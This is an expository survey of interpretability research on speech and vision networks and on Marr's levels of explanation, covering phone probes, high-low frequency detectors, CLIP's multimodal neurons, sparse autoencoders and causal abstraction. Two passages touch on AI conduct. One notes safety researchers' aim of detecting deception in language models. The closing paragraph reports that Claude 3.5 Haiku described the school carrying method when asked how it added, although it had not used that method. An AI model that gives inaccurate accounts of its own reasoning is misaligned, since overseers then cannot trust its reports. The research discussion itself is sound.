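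Some of the extra units reflect differences between speakers, but not many. *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling* (2023) measures how closely HuBERT's units match phonemes, speakers and speakers' gender on a scale from 0 to 100. With 100 units, the score was about 45 for phonemes and below 2 for the other two. Context matters more than the speaker. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) reports that the networks also encode neighbouring phones, using a separate set of directions for each position.

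None of these measures can easily distinguish phones from phonemes, because the labels in most collections mix the two. Pronunciations that leave out a sound make a better test. Some speakers of African American English, for example, say "test" without the final t. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction in African American English* (2026) reports that probes could restore such consonants with about 93–95% accuracy from wav2vec 2.0 and 94–96% from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. It concludes that the networks appear to represent the short form as a variant of the full one, which would be closer to a phoneme than to a phone. However, a probe could also restore the t from a layer that represents the whole word "test", even if the network had no general category for /t/.

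### Adding and subtracting voicing

Linguists describe phonemes by shared properties such as voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds. The sounds b and d are voiced, while p and t are not, and voicing is the main difference between p and b and between t and d. If a network represents voicing as a direction, the step from t to d should be about the same as the step from p to b. For example, if t is (3, 1) and d is (3, 4), the difference is (0, 3). Adding it to p at (1, 1) gives (1, 4), and the average representation of b should lie close to that direction.

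Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, tested this on three networks that had learned only from English speech, using 236 groups of four phones from English recordings and 468 from recordings in 95 other languages. The groups covered 19 phonological features, including voicing, nasality and lip rounding. For each group, the researchers used cosine similarity to compare the calculated b, or its equivalent, with real recordings. The calculation counted as a success if the result was more similar to the right phone than random other phones were, though less similar than a second recording of the right phone. The table gives the success rates for each network's best layer.

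| Representation | English | 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients | 19% | 19% |
| Log-mel energies | 0% | 0% |

WavLM's result on other languages is the most impressive, because 68% of those groups contained a phone that English lacks. The comparison with cepstral coefficients is less clear, because it depends on when the phone is extracted. For the table, Choi and colleagues computed the features for the whole recording and then extracted the phone. When they extracted the phone first, cepstral coefficients succeeded in 67% of the English groups and 50% of the others. Those rates are higher than wav2vec 2.0's in the table for both sets of groups, and higher than HuBERT's for the other languages. A hand-designed feature from 1980 therefore has some of this structure. But the similarities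 between cepstral coefficients were all close to 1, so tiny differences decided success.

In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues tested whether moving a phone's representation along these directions changed its sound. For voicing, they subtracted the average representation of unvoiced consonants from that of voiced ones, added a multiple λ of the difference to one phone in WavLM's last layer, and converted the result to sound with a vocoder, a separate network they had trained to do this. They used eight features and 3,000 recordings, with λ between −5 and 5, and the acoustic measurements changed in the expected direction for all eight features. Increasing λ for a "b" made its voicing start gradually earlier. Adding lip rounding to the vowel in "see" lowered its resonances, as rounding does in French or German, although English has no rounded version of that vowel.

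The networks therefore represent phonological features as matters of degree, whereas linguists traditionally mark them as present or absent. Calculating the directions also requires averaging over many phones. A direction calculated from a single pair, such as b and p, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the averaged direction, probably because the two phones often differ in other ways too. Choi and colleagues tested only one vocoder and acknowledge that some effects may come from it.

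### Sparse autoencoders for speech

Choi and colleagues chose their 19 features in advance, but a sparse autoencoder needs no such list, so it could find features that linguists never named. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper and HuBERT. More than half of the learned features reappeared when they retrained the autoencoders from different random weights. Some features responded to laughter, whispering or environmental noises, which phoneme labels leave out.

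To erase one concept, Aparin and colleagues had to remove between 19% and 27% of the entries. They consider this a small share, but it also means that a concept rarely corresponds to a single entry. They also changed entries while Whisper was running, which reduced its false detections of speech by 70% with almost no increase in word errors. This shows that the entries they changed affect Whisper's output, but the experiment tested how Whisper detects speech, not how it identifies phonemes.

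### Does the network use the phones?

A probe can read information that the network doesn't use. Suppose one unit in a layer represents voicing, and the next layer multiplies it by 0. A probe could read voicing from that unit perfectly, but setting the unit to zero would change nothing in the output. The vocoder experiment has a similar limitation. It changed WavLM's last layer, so only the vocoder processed the result, and the experiment doesn't show whether WavLM uses voicing.

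*Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) reports that a linear probe identified phonemes in HuBERT with 46% accuracy after the last convolutional layer and 87% in the top transformer layers. Other probes identified words with somewhat more than 90% accuracy in layers 9 and 10. When the experimenters subtracted everything a linear model could predict from the phoneme labels, the overall pattern of word accuracy stayed the same. This is a reason for caution, because HuBERT's layers evidently hold some information about words that doesn't depend on a readable label for each phoneme.

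*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out four conditions for concluding that a network uses a piece of information:

1. The network contains the information.
2. Removing it makes the network worse at its task.
3. Removing the same amount of random information does less damage.
4. Putting the information back restores most of the performance.

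Most research on phones in speech networks establishes only the first. For HuBERT, the second very likely holds, because the labels its second network predicts are closely related to phones.

Further training provides indirect evidence that speech networks use phonetic information. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reconstructs a layer's activity from phonetic, acoustic and speaker information, the reverse of the usual probe. Training wav2vec 2.0 to transcribe speech made its upper layers depend more on phonetic information, while training it to identify speakers left the top layers representing almost nothing except the speaker. The network thus keeps phonetic information when it helps with the task, which would be surprising if that information played no part in its output.

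Researchers can test a representation directly by changing it and checking the output. The clearest result comes from text-only networks. English speakers choose "a" or "an" by the first sound of the next word, so a language model has to represent something about pronunciation to choose correctly. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tested three language models, using 1,000 examples where the model chose "a" and 1,000 where it chose "an". Changing the models' activity along a single direction reversed up to 84–90% of the choices.

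A model can also use only part of the information it represents. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) tests how language models that accept audio handle prosody, the melody and emphasis of speech. Probes could read more about prosody from a late layer than appeared in the models' answers. Adding the relevant direction to that layer shifted the answers, so the models used some of the information, but not all of it.

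*Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024) reports the closest experiment for phonemes in a speech network. In fluent speech, the n in "green beans" often sounds like m because the lips are already closing for the b. A version of wav2vec 2.0 trained to output letters can still predict the n. To trace how, the researchers swapped activity inside its transformer layers between recordings and looked for swaps that changed the predicted letter from m to n. This directly tests which activity the network uses, but the network outputs letters, and m and n happen to match the phonemes /m/ and /n/. The phoneme /k/ would be a harder case, since English spells it differently in "cat", "kit" and "queen". If changing the activity along one direction altered the output correctly in all three words, that would be much stronger evidence that the network uses a phoneme.

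## What do vision networks learn that no designer had thought of?

In his 2008 slides *Deep Learning*, Yann LeCun described recognition systems with several stages, each a bank of filters followed by pooling. Engineers knew what to put into the first stage, but LeCun wrote, "We can't build the second layer features by hand!"

A designer can picture the stripe or edge that a first-layer filter should match. But a second-layer filter in AlexNet has 1,200 weights, covering 5 by 5 positions in the responses of 48 first-layer filters, and few people have any intuition about which combinations will help tell a fox from a cat. To get around this problem, some researchers tried storing templates instead of learning filters, and LeCun's slides list Lowe, the designer of SIFT, among them. LeCun trained his second-layer filters. He could only guess what they were, and captioned a picture of them "like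 V4?", after an area in the middle of the primate visual system.

Researchers have since described many features from these deeper layers. Some surprised the people who found them, though several turned out to have precedents in neuroscience or older computer vision.

### Familiar and unfamiliar units in InceptionV1

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, sorted the 1,056 units in the first five layers of a Google network into families. For each unit, they examined pictures made by activation maximisation, photographs that activated the unit, and its weights to the layers before and after. They studied some units in enough detail to fill a separate article, and others for a few minutes.

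The first layer would have held few surprises for an engineer. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of the catalogue, 85% of its filters are either Gabor filters or detectors of colour contrast. In the second layer, "complex Gabor" units respond to an edge at one angle, whichever side is darker. They do this by adding up a Gabor filter and its negative. If the first gives r, the second gives −r, and because each unit sets negative values to zero, the sum is

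max(0, r) + max(0, −r) = |r|.

Hubel and Wiesel had found cells like this in the visual cortex, and HOG also counts both kinds of edge alike.

About a quarter of the third layer's units detect lines, and others detect corners, small curves or textures. The fourth layer has units for small circles and triangles. It also has "black and white" units, which have negative weights to nearly all the colour detectors below them and so respond when colour is absent. The fifth layer has more than a dozen families of units, including detectors for object boundaries, small heads and fur that parts like hair on a head. Olah and colleagues could not describe many of this layer's other units simply. Some seemed to be an early step toward detecting an animal's body part but still responded to many other things.

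The share of units with a familiar description therefore falls with depth, but it is hard to say how fast. Olah and colleagues call their families of units ad hoc, and suspect that some are real groupings and others are just convenient. In 2020 they estimated that they understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers.

Whether a unit counts as familiar also depends on the list of concepts it is compared with, and Network Dissection's list has few simple patterns. When MIT CSAIL applied the method to the first layer of an AlexNet-type network, only 13 of the 96 units matched a concept. Five of them matched "veined", three "red" and one "sky". The method can also give a unit a misleading name. It linked one fifth-layer unit in InceptionV1 to cats, but Olah and colleagues think the unit detects whiskers that point left.

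### High-low frequency detectors

Fifteen units in the fourth layer respond to a fine pattern on one side of their region and a coarse or smooth one on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a later article from Olah's group, presents them as a feature the group would not have expected to find. In photographs, they often respond where a sharp object meets a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head feathers in front of distant leaves. But they also respond to the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark, so they are not simply boundary detectors.

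The group checked this description with activation maximisation, which produced the same contrast between fine and coarse each time, even when the program had to make varied pictures. The researchers also drew artificial patterns with a different spatial frequency on each side, rotated them, and changed the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

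The weights explain how the network computes the response. The earlier layer might have contained units for oriented texture contrasts already, which the detectors could simply have combined. Instead, all the detectors draw on the same two groups of units, one that responds to fine textures in general and one that responds to coarse ones, and arrange them differently in space. To confirm the grouping, the researchers used a factorisation that writes the weight from earlier unit c at position p as

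W(p, c) ≈ S₁(p) · H(c) + S₂(p) · L(c),

where H and L are lists of non-negative numbers that say how much each earlier unit belongs to the fine group and to the coarse group. The spatial patterns S₁ and S₂ turned out to be nearly equal with opposite signs. If F(p) is the total response of the fine group at a position and C(p) that of the coarse group, a detector therefore computes approximately

max( 0, Σ S(p) · ( F(p) − C(p) ) ), summed over the positions p.

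Suppose S has the weights

1, 0, −1

2, 0, −2

1, 0, −1,

and the left column of positions covers feathers, with F = 3 and C = 1, while the right column covers blurred leaves, with F = 0 and C = 2. The difference F − C is 2 on the left and −2 on the right, so the response is 4 · 2 + 4 · 2 = 16. It is 0 if feathers fill the whole region, and also 0 if the feathers are on the right, because the sum is then −16. Another unit in the family responds to that arrangement.

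These example weights are a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector that measures how brightness changes from left to right. The article notes in an aside that the columns of the learned weights resemble one. So the network applies an operation familiar to vision engineers to a map of how fine the texture is. A Gaussian derivative on the original image could miss the boundary if feathers and leaves were equally bright on average.

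In the next layer, the detectors mainly support units that respond to the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 units with the strongest weights from high-low frequency detectors, eight help detect boundaries. One of them combines frequency contrast with edges, colour contrast and the ends of lines, and responds regardless of which side is finer. Other units have negative weights to the detectors, which lets them respond to unbroken regions. These findings come from weights and responses, and the article does not report how much worse the network becomes at recognising or separating objects without the detectors.

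The group found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always about 30% of the way through the network. In the three other networks whose weights it factorised, it again found a fine and a coarse component. InceptionV1 passes its signals through a narrow layer at this point, which might by itself have produced such a tidy result, but the other networks have no such bottleneck.

### Blur boundaries in AlexNet and in mice

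Entezari and Bair had already reported this feature in December 2019, in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, as "blur-contrast boundary" units in AlexNet. They were following up a study of macaque monkeys in which some V4 neurons preferred blurred shapes, and they showed the network the same kind of shapes. The stricter test they had designed in advance for a blur preference caught only one boundary unit in the second layer, because blurring the whole shape both raises and lowers the response of a unit that prefers blur on one side and detail on the other. They then looked at the photographs that most excited all 256 units, and estimated that 36 units were mainly of this type and 16 more partly so.

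Vision scientists already had the term "second-order" for boundaries between regions that differ in texture but not in brightness. Entezari and Bair connect their units with these boundaries and cite work from 1998 on neurons in cats that respond to them. Computer vision engineers had also used texture boundaries before AlexNet. In 2004, Jitendra Malik, the Berkeley sceptic, published a boundary detector with David Martin and Charless Fowlkes that compared the brightness, colour and texture in the two halves of a small disc and used a trained classifier to combine the differences. But it was surprising that a network trained only to name objects would develop a whole family of units for one particular difference in texture.

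Entezari and Bair predicted that the visual cortex might contain similar cells. Ding, Tran and colleagues have since reported something close to this in mice, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Nature Neuroscience, February 2026). A preprint of the study, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, appeared in 2023.

Researchers showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. They then used the network to create 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible while each still produced at least 85% of the strongest predicted response. The next day they showed such images to the same mice. On average, the neurons responded at 75% of the level produced by their best image, the one with the strongest predicted response. Changing the best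 image in random directions produced images that were closer to it but drew only 55% of the response to the varied images.

For many neurons, the images had two parts. One part could contain any piece of a certain texture, but the other had to contain one fixed pattern. About three quarters of the neurons preferred finer detail in the part with the interchangeable texture. When Ding and colleagues filled the outlines of photographed birds and their backgrounds with artificial stripes, 99% of the neurons preferred images containing a boundary. For 39%, the two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in the fineness of the stripes.

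Ding and colleagues consider this a close parallel to high-low frequency detectors, but InceptionV1's detectors respond to any coarse texture on the coarse side, whereas the mouse neurons respond to a particular pattern there. The results with stripes also come from the predictive network, not from the animals. Even so, researchers made a prediction about the brain by studying a learned recogniser, which the engineers had complained would teach them nothing about vision, and later experiments at least partly supported that prediction.

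### Heads in one pose and in any pose

InceptionV1 also has a surprising way of recognising a dog's head whichever way the head faces. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah's group, describes two parallel chains of units that run through several layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each chain inhibits the other, and later units add up the two results.

The inhibition makes this different from ordinary pooling. Suppose a head facing left gives the left chain 5 points of evidence and the right chain 2. After each chain subtracts the other's evidence and sets negative values to zero, they have 3 and 0, and the combined unit responds with 3. A tangle of fur without a clear direction might give both chains 5. Both then drop to 0, so the combined unit doesn't respond, whereas a unit that kept the larger value would respond with 5, as it would to the head.

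The general strategy was not new. LeCun's 2008 slides already showed stacked pairs of layers in which the second responds to several variants of what the first detects, and engineers of part-based detectors had trained separate templates for different views of an object and kept the best score. But nobody had designed the intermediate parts, such as the detectors for parting fur, which Olah and colleagues attribute to the many dogs in ImageNet. A designer could easily have named parting fur, but would have had little reason to think of it before seeing the unit. The evidence for the chains is again the weights and the pictures that excite the units.

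### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with their captions. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some of CLIP's units respond to the same subject in very different forms. The best-known one responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, pictures of spiders, and images of the written word "spider".

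Engineers had built separate systems to read printed text and to recognise objects, so a single feature for both would have been an odd thing to design. Neuroscientists were less likely to be surprised by one, because in 2005 they had reported a human brain cell that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her in costume, and to her printed name.

Goh and colleagues relied partly on pictures that excite the units, but they also tested whether a written label could override an object, as it should if CLIP represents a written word in much the same way as the thing it names. They stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This is good evidence that written words affect the output, though it doesn't prove that one particular unit was responsible. They also chose the name "Spider-Man unit" after studying the unit.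 It responds to ordinary spiders too, so someone who knew only the name would predict its behaviour badly.

### Texture in place of shape

Some unexpected properties belong to a whole network and not to one unit. Pictures of learned features had encouraged the view that networks assemble edges into parts and parts into the shapes of objects. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures whose shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. They measured

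shape bias = (answers that match the shape) / (answers that match the shape or the texture).

If a network is shown 100 pictures that each combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and it labels 20 by shape, 60 by texture and the rest as something else, its shape bias is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. Shape bias was about 96% for people and about 22% for ResNet-50.

Engineers had some reason to expect texture to be very useful, because systems built on visual words recognised many objects while ignoring how the patches were arranged. But few people had expected a network that could in principle learn whole shapes to prefer texture so strongly. Convolution alone does not explain the preference. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of many paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, its shape bias rose to about 81%.

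Larger models have moved closer to people's preference for shape. Google researchers reported in 2023 that a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters had a shape bias of 87%. Burgert and colleagues challenged the original interpretation in 2025, arguing that pictures with conflicting clues force a choice that ordinary photographs don't require. They removed shape, texture and colour one at a time and concluded that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, and not on texture as such. The two experiments measure different things, so a network can classify mostly by texture when the clues conflict and still lose more accuracy when small outlines disappear than when texture does.

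### Features that a layer's units do not show

The catalogue of InceptionV1 treats each unit as one feature, which is unreliable because of superposition. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same early layers and found interpretable features, including further curve detectors, that were not visible in single units. Even the 1,056 best-studied units in vision are therefore an incomplete list of what those layers represent.

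*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) applied the method to the network's later layers, which split into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Certain kinds of features were concentrated in certain branches, and this pattern seemed consistent across layers. It arose in training, like the split between colour and greyscale in AlexNet.

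Much larger dictionaries now exist for vision transformers. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one for DINOv2, which Meta trained on photographs without labels. The version studied divides a picture into 256 squares and keeps a list of 768 numbers, called a token, for each. It also keeps five tokens that belong to no square, one to summarise the picture and four "registers" for other global information. The dictionary is a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 entries, trained on 1.4 million pictures, with about eight entries allowed to be active per token. It accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the network's activity.

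To see which entries matter for which task, they trained simple linear classifiers on DINOv2's output. The importance of entry i for a category is

importance(i) = (average activity of i) × (d(i) · w),

where d(i) is the direction of the entry and w the classifier's list of weights for the category.

Many of the important entries would have made sense to a feature engineer. The 50 most important ones for dividing a picture into objects were all active along outlines. To study the entries used for estimating distance, Fel and colleagues altered pictures to suppress some clues and keep others, and found three main groups. One responded to converging lines of perspective, another to shadows and soft changes in light, and the third to abrupt changes in the fineness of texture. The third group resembles high-low frequency detectors, although DINOv2 has a different architecture and learned without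 labels. Painters have used perspective and shading for centuries, so the network learned clues that people already knew from outside computer vision.

The registers were less predictable. Hundreds of entries were active only on the registers, and they seemed to respond to properties of the whole photograph, such as motion blur, lighting, wide-angle lens distortion or the bright patterns that water casts. Only one entry was active exclusively on the summary token, and it was active for every picture. Photographers have names for all the register properties, but nobody had designed the network to represent them there. Fel and colleagues identified these properties by looking at examples, which is weaker evidence than the altered pictures provide for distance.

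The strangest entries are what Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts. For categories such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important entries is active over most of the picture except on the animal. When they covered the rabbit, the entry became inactive across the surrounding grass as well, so a heat map of the entry could mislead a reader into thinking that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass. They interpret the entry as a kind of negation, meaning that the rabbit exists but is not in that part of the picture.

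SIFT and HOG features depend only on nearby pixels, so no engineer could have built this from them. In a transformer, attention can carry information about the rabbit to every square. The masking test shows convincingly that the entry depends on the rabbit. It is less clear whether the network itself computes a negation, because the autoencoder might produce the same pattern from something simpler.

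Suppose DINOv2 adds a direction g, for "there is a rabbit in the picture", to every token, and a second direction l, for "the rabbit is here", to the tokens on the rabbit. The tokens on the grass then have the activity g, and those on the rabbit have g + l. Describing a rabbit token takes two entries from a dictionary that contains g and l, but only one from a dictionary that contains g and g + l. The second dictionary therefore suits an autoencoder that can use just a few entries per token. Its entry for g will be active everywhere except on the rabbit, and will become inactive if someone covers the rabbit, as an Elsewhere concept does.

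Another constraint adds to this effect. To make their dictionary more stable, Fel and colleagues required every entry to be a weighted average of activity that the network produces. In this example, g and g + l can both be entries, but l cannot, because it never occurs without g. The importance formula also favours entries that cover a large area. At equal strength, an entry active on 200 squares has 40 times the average activity of one active on the five squares of an ear.

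A linear probe trained on the grass to detect g could help decide between the two explanations. If the simpler one is right, the probe should also detect g on the rabbit's own squares, where the Elsewhere entry is inactive. If the network computes a negation, the signal should be missing there.

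## Which of Marr's levels does interpretability explain?

Calling a unit a detector for parting fur describes what the unit responds to, but does not explain why the network needs it. The neuroscientist David Marr made a similar complaint about his own field in the 1970s. Physiologists had found cells in monkeys' brains that responded to hands, but Marr wrote in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, that "finding a hand-detector certainly did not allow us to program one."

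Marr wanted explanations at three levels and used a cash register as his example. The computational theory states what the machine does and why. The register adds prices because addition fits our sense of a fair bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order and grouping of the goods don't change the total, and returning an item cancels its price. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine adds, for instance by adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying a one when necessary. The level of implementation covers the physical parts, such as cogwheels or transistors.

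An earlier version of the scheme, in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), had four levels, with a level of mechanisms between the algorithm and the hardware. Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) gives adders, multipliers and memories as examples of mechanisms. It also explains that the levels are only loosely connected, since a digital computer and an arrangement of lasers and photographic plates need different algorithms to compute the same Fourier transform. At the end of *Vision* (1982), Marr writes that it would be pointless to explain a Fourier transform algorithm through the transistors of the computer that runs it.

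### A theory of edges at three levels

Marr and Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of Edge Detection*, applied this scheme to vision. They began with the purpose of early vision, which is to work out from an image where the surfaces are, which way they face, how much light they reflect and how the light falls on them. These properties change abruptly at a crease, a scratch or the border of a shadow. Image brightness usually changes there too, which is why edge detection looks for changes in brightness.

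Such changes range in size from the grain of a table to its shadow, so Marr and Hildreth blurred the image by several amounts and searched each copy separately. They required the blur to keep only a narrow range of spatial frequencies, so that each copy contains changes of roughly one size, and to average only nearby points, because the physical causes are local. These requirements conflict, since a filter that is narrow in frequency is wide in space. The Gaussian is the best compromise because it minimizes the product of the two widths. Scale-space theory derives the same filter from different axioms.

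The algorithm relies on the fact that brightness changes most steeply in the middle of an edge. The slope has its peak there, so the slope of the slope, or second derivative, passes through zero. To avoid searching through all directions, Marr and Hildreth used the Laplacian, which adds the horizontal and vertical second derivatives and treats every direction alike. Blurring and taking the Laplacian then need only one round filter,

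∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) · (1 − r²/2σ²) · exp(−r²/2σ²),

where r is the distance from the centre and σ the amount of blur. A program applies the filter and marks the zero-crossings, the places where the result changes sign.

For example, a blurred row of pixels across an edge might have the values

10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 60, 70, 70, 70.

A simple version of the second derivative adds a pixel's two neighbours and subtracts twice the pixel itself. For the pixel with the value 20, this gives 10 + 40 − 40 = 10. The seven inner pixels give

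0, 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0,

and the sign changes at the pixel with the value 40, exactly halfway between dark and bright. Changing the overall brightness or contrast doesn't move the crossing.

The method also finds crossings that are not edges. In the row 10, 20, 40, 50, 60, 80, 90, brightness rises in two steps with a gentler slope between them, and the inner pixels give 10, −10, 0, 10, −10. There is a crossing in each step and a third on the gentler slope, at the value 50. The reference page *Zero Crossing Detector* also warns that some crossings are hard to associate with edges. Marr and Hildreth attributed a crossing to a single physical cause only if it appeared at the same place and angle at two or more neighbouring amounts of blur.

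For the implementation, Marr and Hildreth proposed that X-cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex, carry the filtered image, and that some simple cells in the cortex detect the zero-crossings. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so one kind of X-cell would signal positive values and another kind negative ones. A simple cell that fires only when neighboring X-cells of both kinds are active would then mark the crossing between them. Marr and Hildreth rejected the more obvious idea that simple cells do the filtering themselves, partly because four directions are enough to measure second derivatives and simple cells respond to about twelve. Even if this proposal about cells were wrong, the reasons for looking for edges would still hold.

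### One filter with several uses

Bertoni's group found a filter of this shape in a trained network. The shape identifies a step in the network's algorithm, but a researcher can't tell what the step is for without knowing what later layers do with the result. Marr and Hildreth used the places where the filter's output is zero. SIFT finds the places where it peaks, and one of the eight patterns in ConvNeXt uses the Laplacian to sharpen the feature map.

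Marr and Hildreth doubted that a cell with a bar-shaped filter detects bars, because it may respond more strongly to a bright edge than to a dim bar. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 2, −1 gives a response of 8 to a dim bar (0, 4, 0) and 20 to a bright edge (0, 20, 20). Units in neural networks have the same ambiguity, which is one reason the images that most excite a unit are an unreliable guide to its ordinary behaviour.

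### Type 1 and Type 2 theories

Some problems may have no computational theory. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Marr called a theory Type 1 if it states what a computation is and why, independently of any algorithm, as the theory of the Fourier transform does. A Type 2 theory is needed when many processes act at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description". Marr's example was protein folding. Many forces act on the chain, but at any moment only a few determine how it folds. A simplified theory has to leave some forces out, and it will fail when one of them matters. The most promising studies of the time therefore simulated the whole process in detail.

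This distinction is an early form of the question of whether a trained neural network has a short explanation. If vision is like protein folding, the shortest accurate account of a network that recognises objects well may be nearly as long as its list of weights. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording took roughly this view in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights, and concluded that the code is far easier to understand than the trained network.

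Marr warned that someone who settles for a Type 2 theory may overlook a principle hidden among the many small decisions that any program requires, and that failing to find a principle doesn't prove there is none. He also warned that someone who insists on a principle may end up with one that is only approximately true. For example, Béla Julesz had proposed a very clean theory that people can tell two textures apart only if their brightness values differ in first- or second-order statistics. He then found textures that differ in this way and still look the same. Marr preferred his own account of texture, a rather messy collection of grouping processes. He regarded the two types of theory as the ends of a spectrum.

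Marr was harsh about Type 2 programs that performed badly, because performing well might be their only virtue. Most AI programs of the 1970s performed badly, but neural networks have performed well since 2012, so Marr's criterion no longer gives a reason to dismiss them. Their success doesn't show which type of theory they need, and different parts of a network may need different types. Eight patterns describe most of what the depthwise filters in ConvNeXt do, but nobody has found a comparable summary of its pointwise weights.

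### Disagreement about where the methods belong

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) sorted the methods of neuroscience and interpretability by Marr's levels. In their view, interpretability research has concentrated on implementation, because it mostly maps functions onto parts of a network. They place sparse autoencoders at the level of representation and algorithm, and consider the computational level relatively underexplored. Work at the computational level starts from behaviour. Their examples include the pictures of cats with elephant skin, which showed what kind of information a network used before anyone had explained how the network used it.

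Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, assign more of the field to the middle level. They distinguish semantic interpretation, which asks what a network represents, from algorithmic interpretation, which asks what operations it performs on those representations. Probes, Network Dissection and sparse autoencoders are semantic, and circuits are algorithmic. Without such work, they argue, one can apply Marr's levels to a trained network only trivially, by calling its activations the representations and its forward pass the algorithm, which would be true of every network.

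The two accounts therefore disagree about circuits, and the older scheme with four levels may help. A "complex Gabor" unit in InceptionV1 is a mechanism that many different algorithms could use, like an adder in a computer. Knowing how the unit works is more informative than knowing where it is, but it isn't the same as knowing the algorithm.

Carlos Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021) uses the levels to sort questions rather than methods. Questions about what a system does and why belong to the computational level, questions about how it does it belong to the algorithmic level, and questions about where it does it belong to the implementation level. Different people need different answers. An applicant refused a loan wants to know why, while a developer repairing the system wants to know how and where. A heat map of the important inputs may help the applicant but be of little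 use to the developer. Zednik's scheme suggests that the opacity objection combined several complaints, since an engineer could learn exactly how a network worked and still not know why that way of working suited the task.

Deception is a practical example, because safety researchers hope to find it inside language models. According to He and colleagues, the lower levels cover how a model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and which of its parts do this. But a researcher also needs to know what counts as lying for an AI system and what deception achieves for it. A unit that responds to false sentences might be active when a model lies, writes fiction or quotes someone else's mistake, and the researcher can't tell which of these cases matter without a definition of deception.

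This doesn't mean researchers should always begin with theory. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki, whom He and colleagues mention, argues for starting with the activity of neurons and then asking what it could be for, because ideas from everyday psychology may mislead people who start from the top. The blur-boundary units in AlexNet support his argument, because no theory of object recognition had led anyone to look for them. Naming the feature gave researchers part of the representation, from which they could guess its purpose, but they still had to test that guess separately.

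### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is one way to connect an algorithm with its implementation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, applied it to neural networks. Researchers write down an algorithm they think the network follows, make the same change in the algorithm and in the network, and compare the results.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. For the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For the input (4, 5, 9), S is 9. The researcher copies the activity thought to represent S from the network's run on the second input into its run on the first. If the network then outputs 12, as the algorithm would when adding 9 + 3, the copied activity plays the role of S. If it still outputs 6, the network doesn't use that activity. The experiment can also distinguish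 between algorithms, because if the copied activity represented b + c instead, which is 14 for the second input, the network would output 1 + 14 = 15.

The measure of success is

interchange accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree) / (all swaps).

In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used a version of this method on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. They asked it whether an amount of money lay between two limits. The model's behaviour matched an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit.

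A high score means less if the researcher may translate freely between the algorithm's variables and the network's activity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues used a sufficiently flexible translation to get a score of 100% on a language task for models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Activity in a random network still contains most of the information in the input, so a complicated translation can extract the input, do the calculation itself and write back whatever activity produces the required answer. Researchers therefore have to justify a simple translation, such as a single direction, before they can infer much about the network from the score.

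### How language models add

Several recent studies examine how language models do addition, the cash register's task. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum, and another worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had correctly identified the computation as addition but given the wrong algorithm. The researchers worked with a simplified copy of the network, and reported that their tools gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

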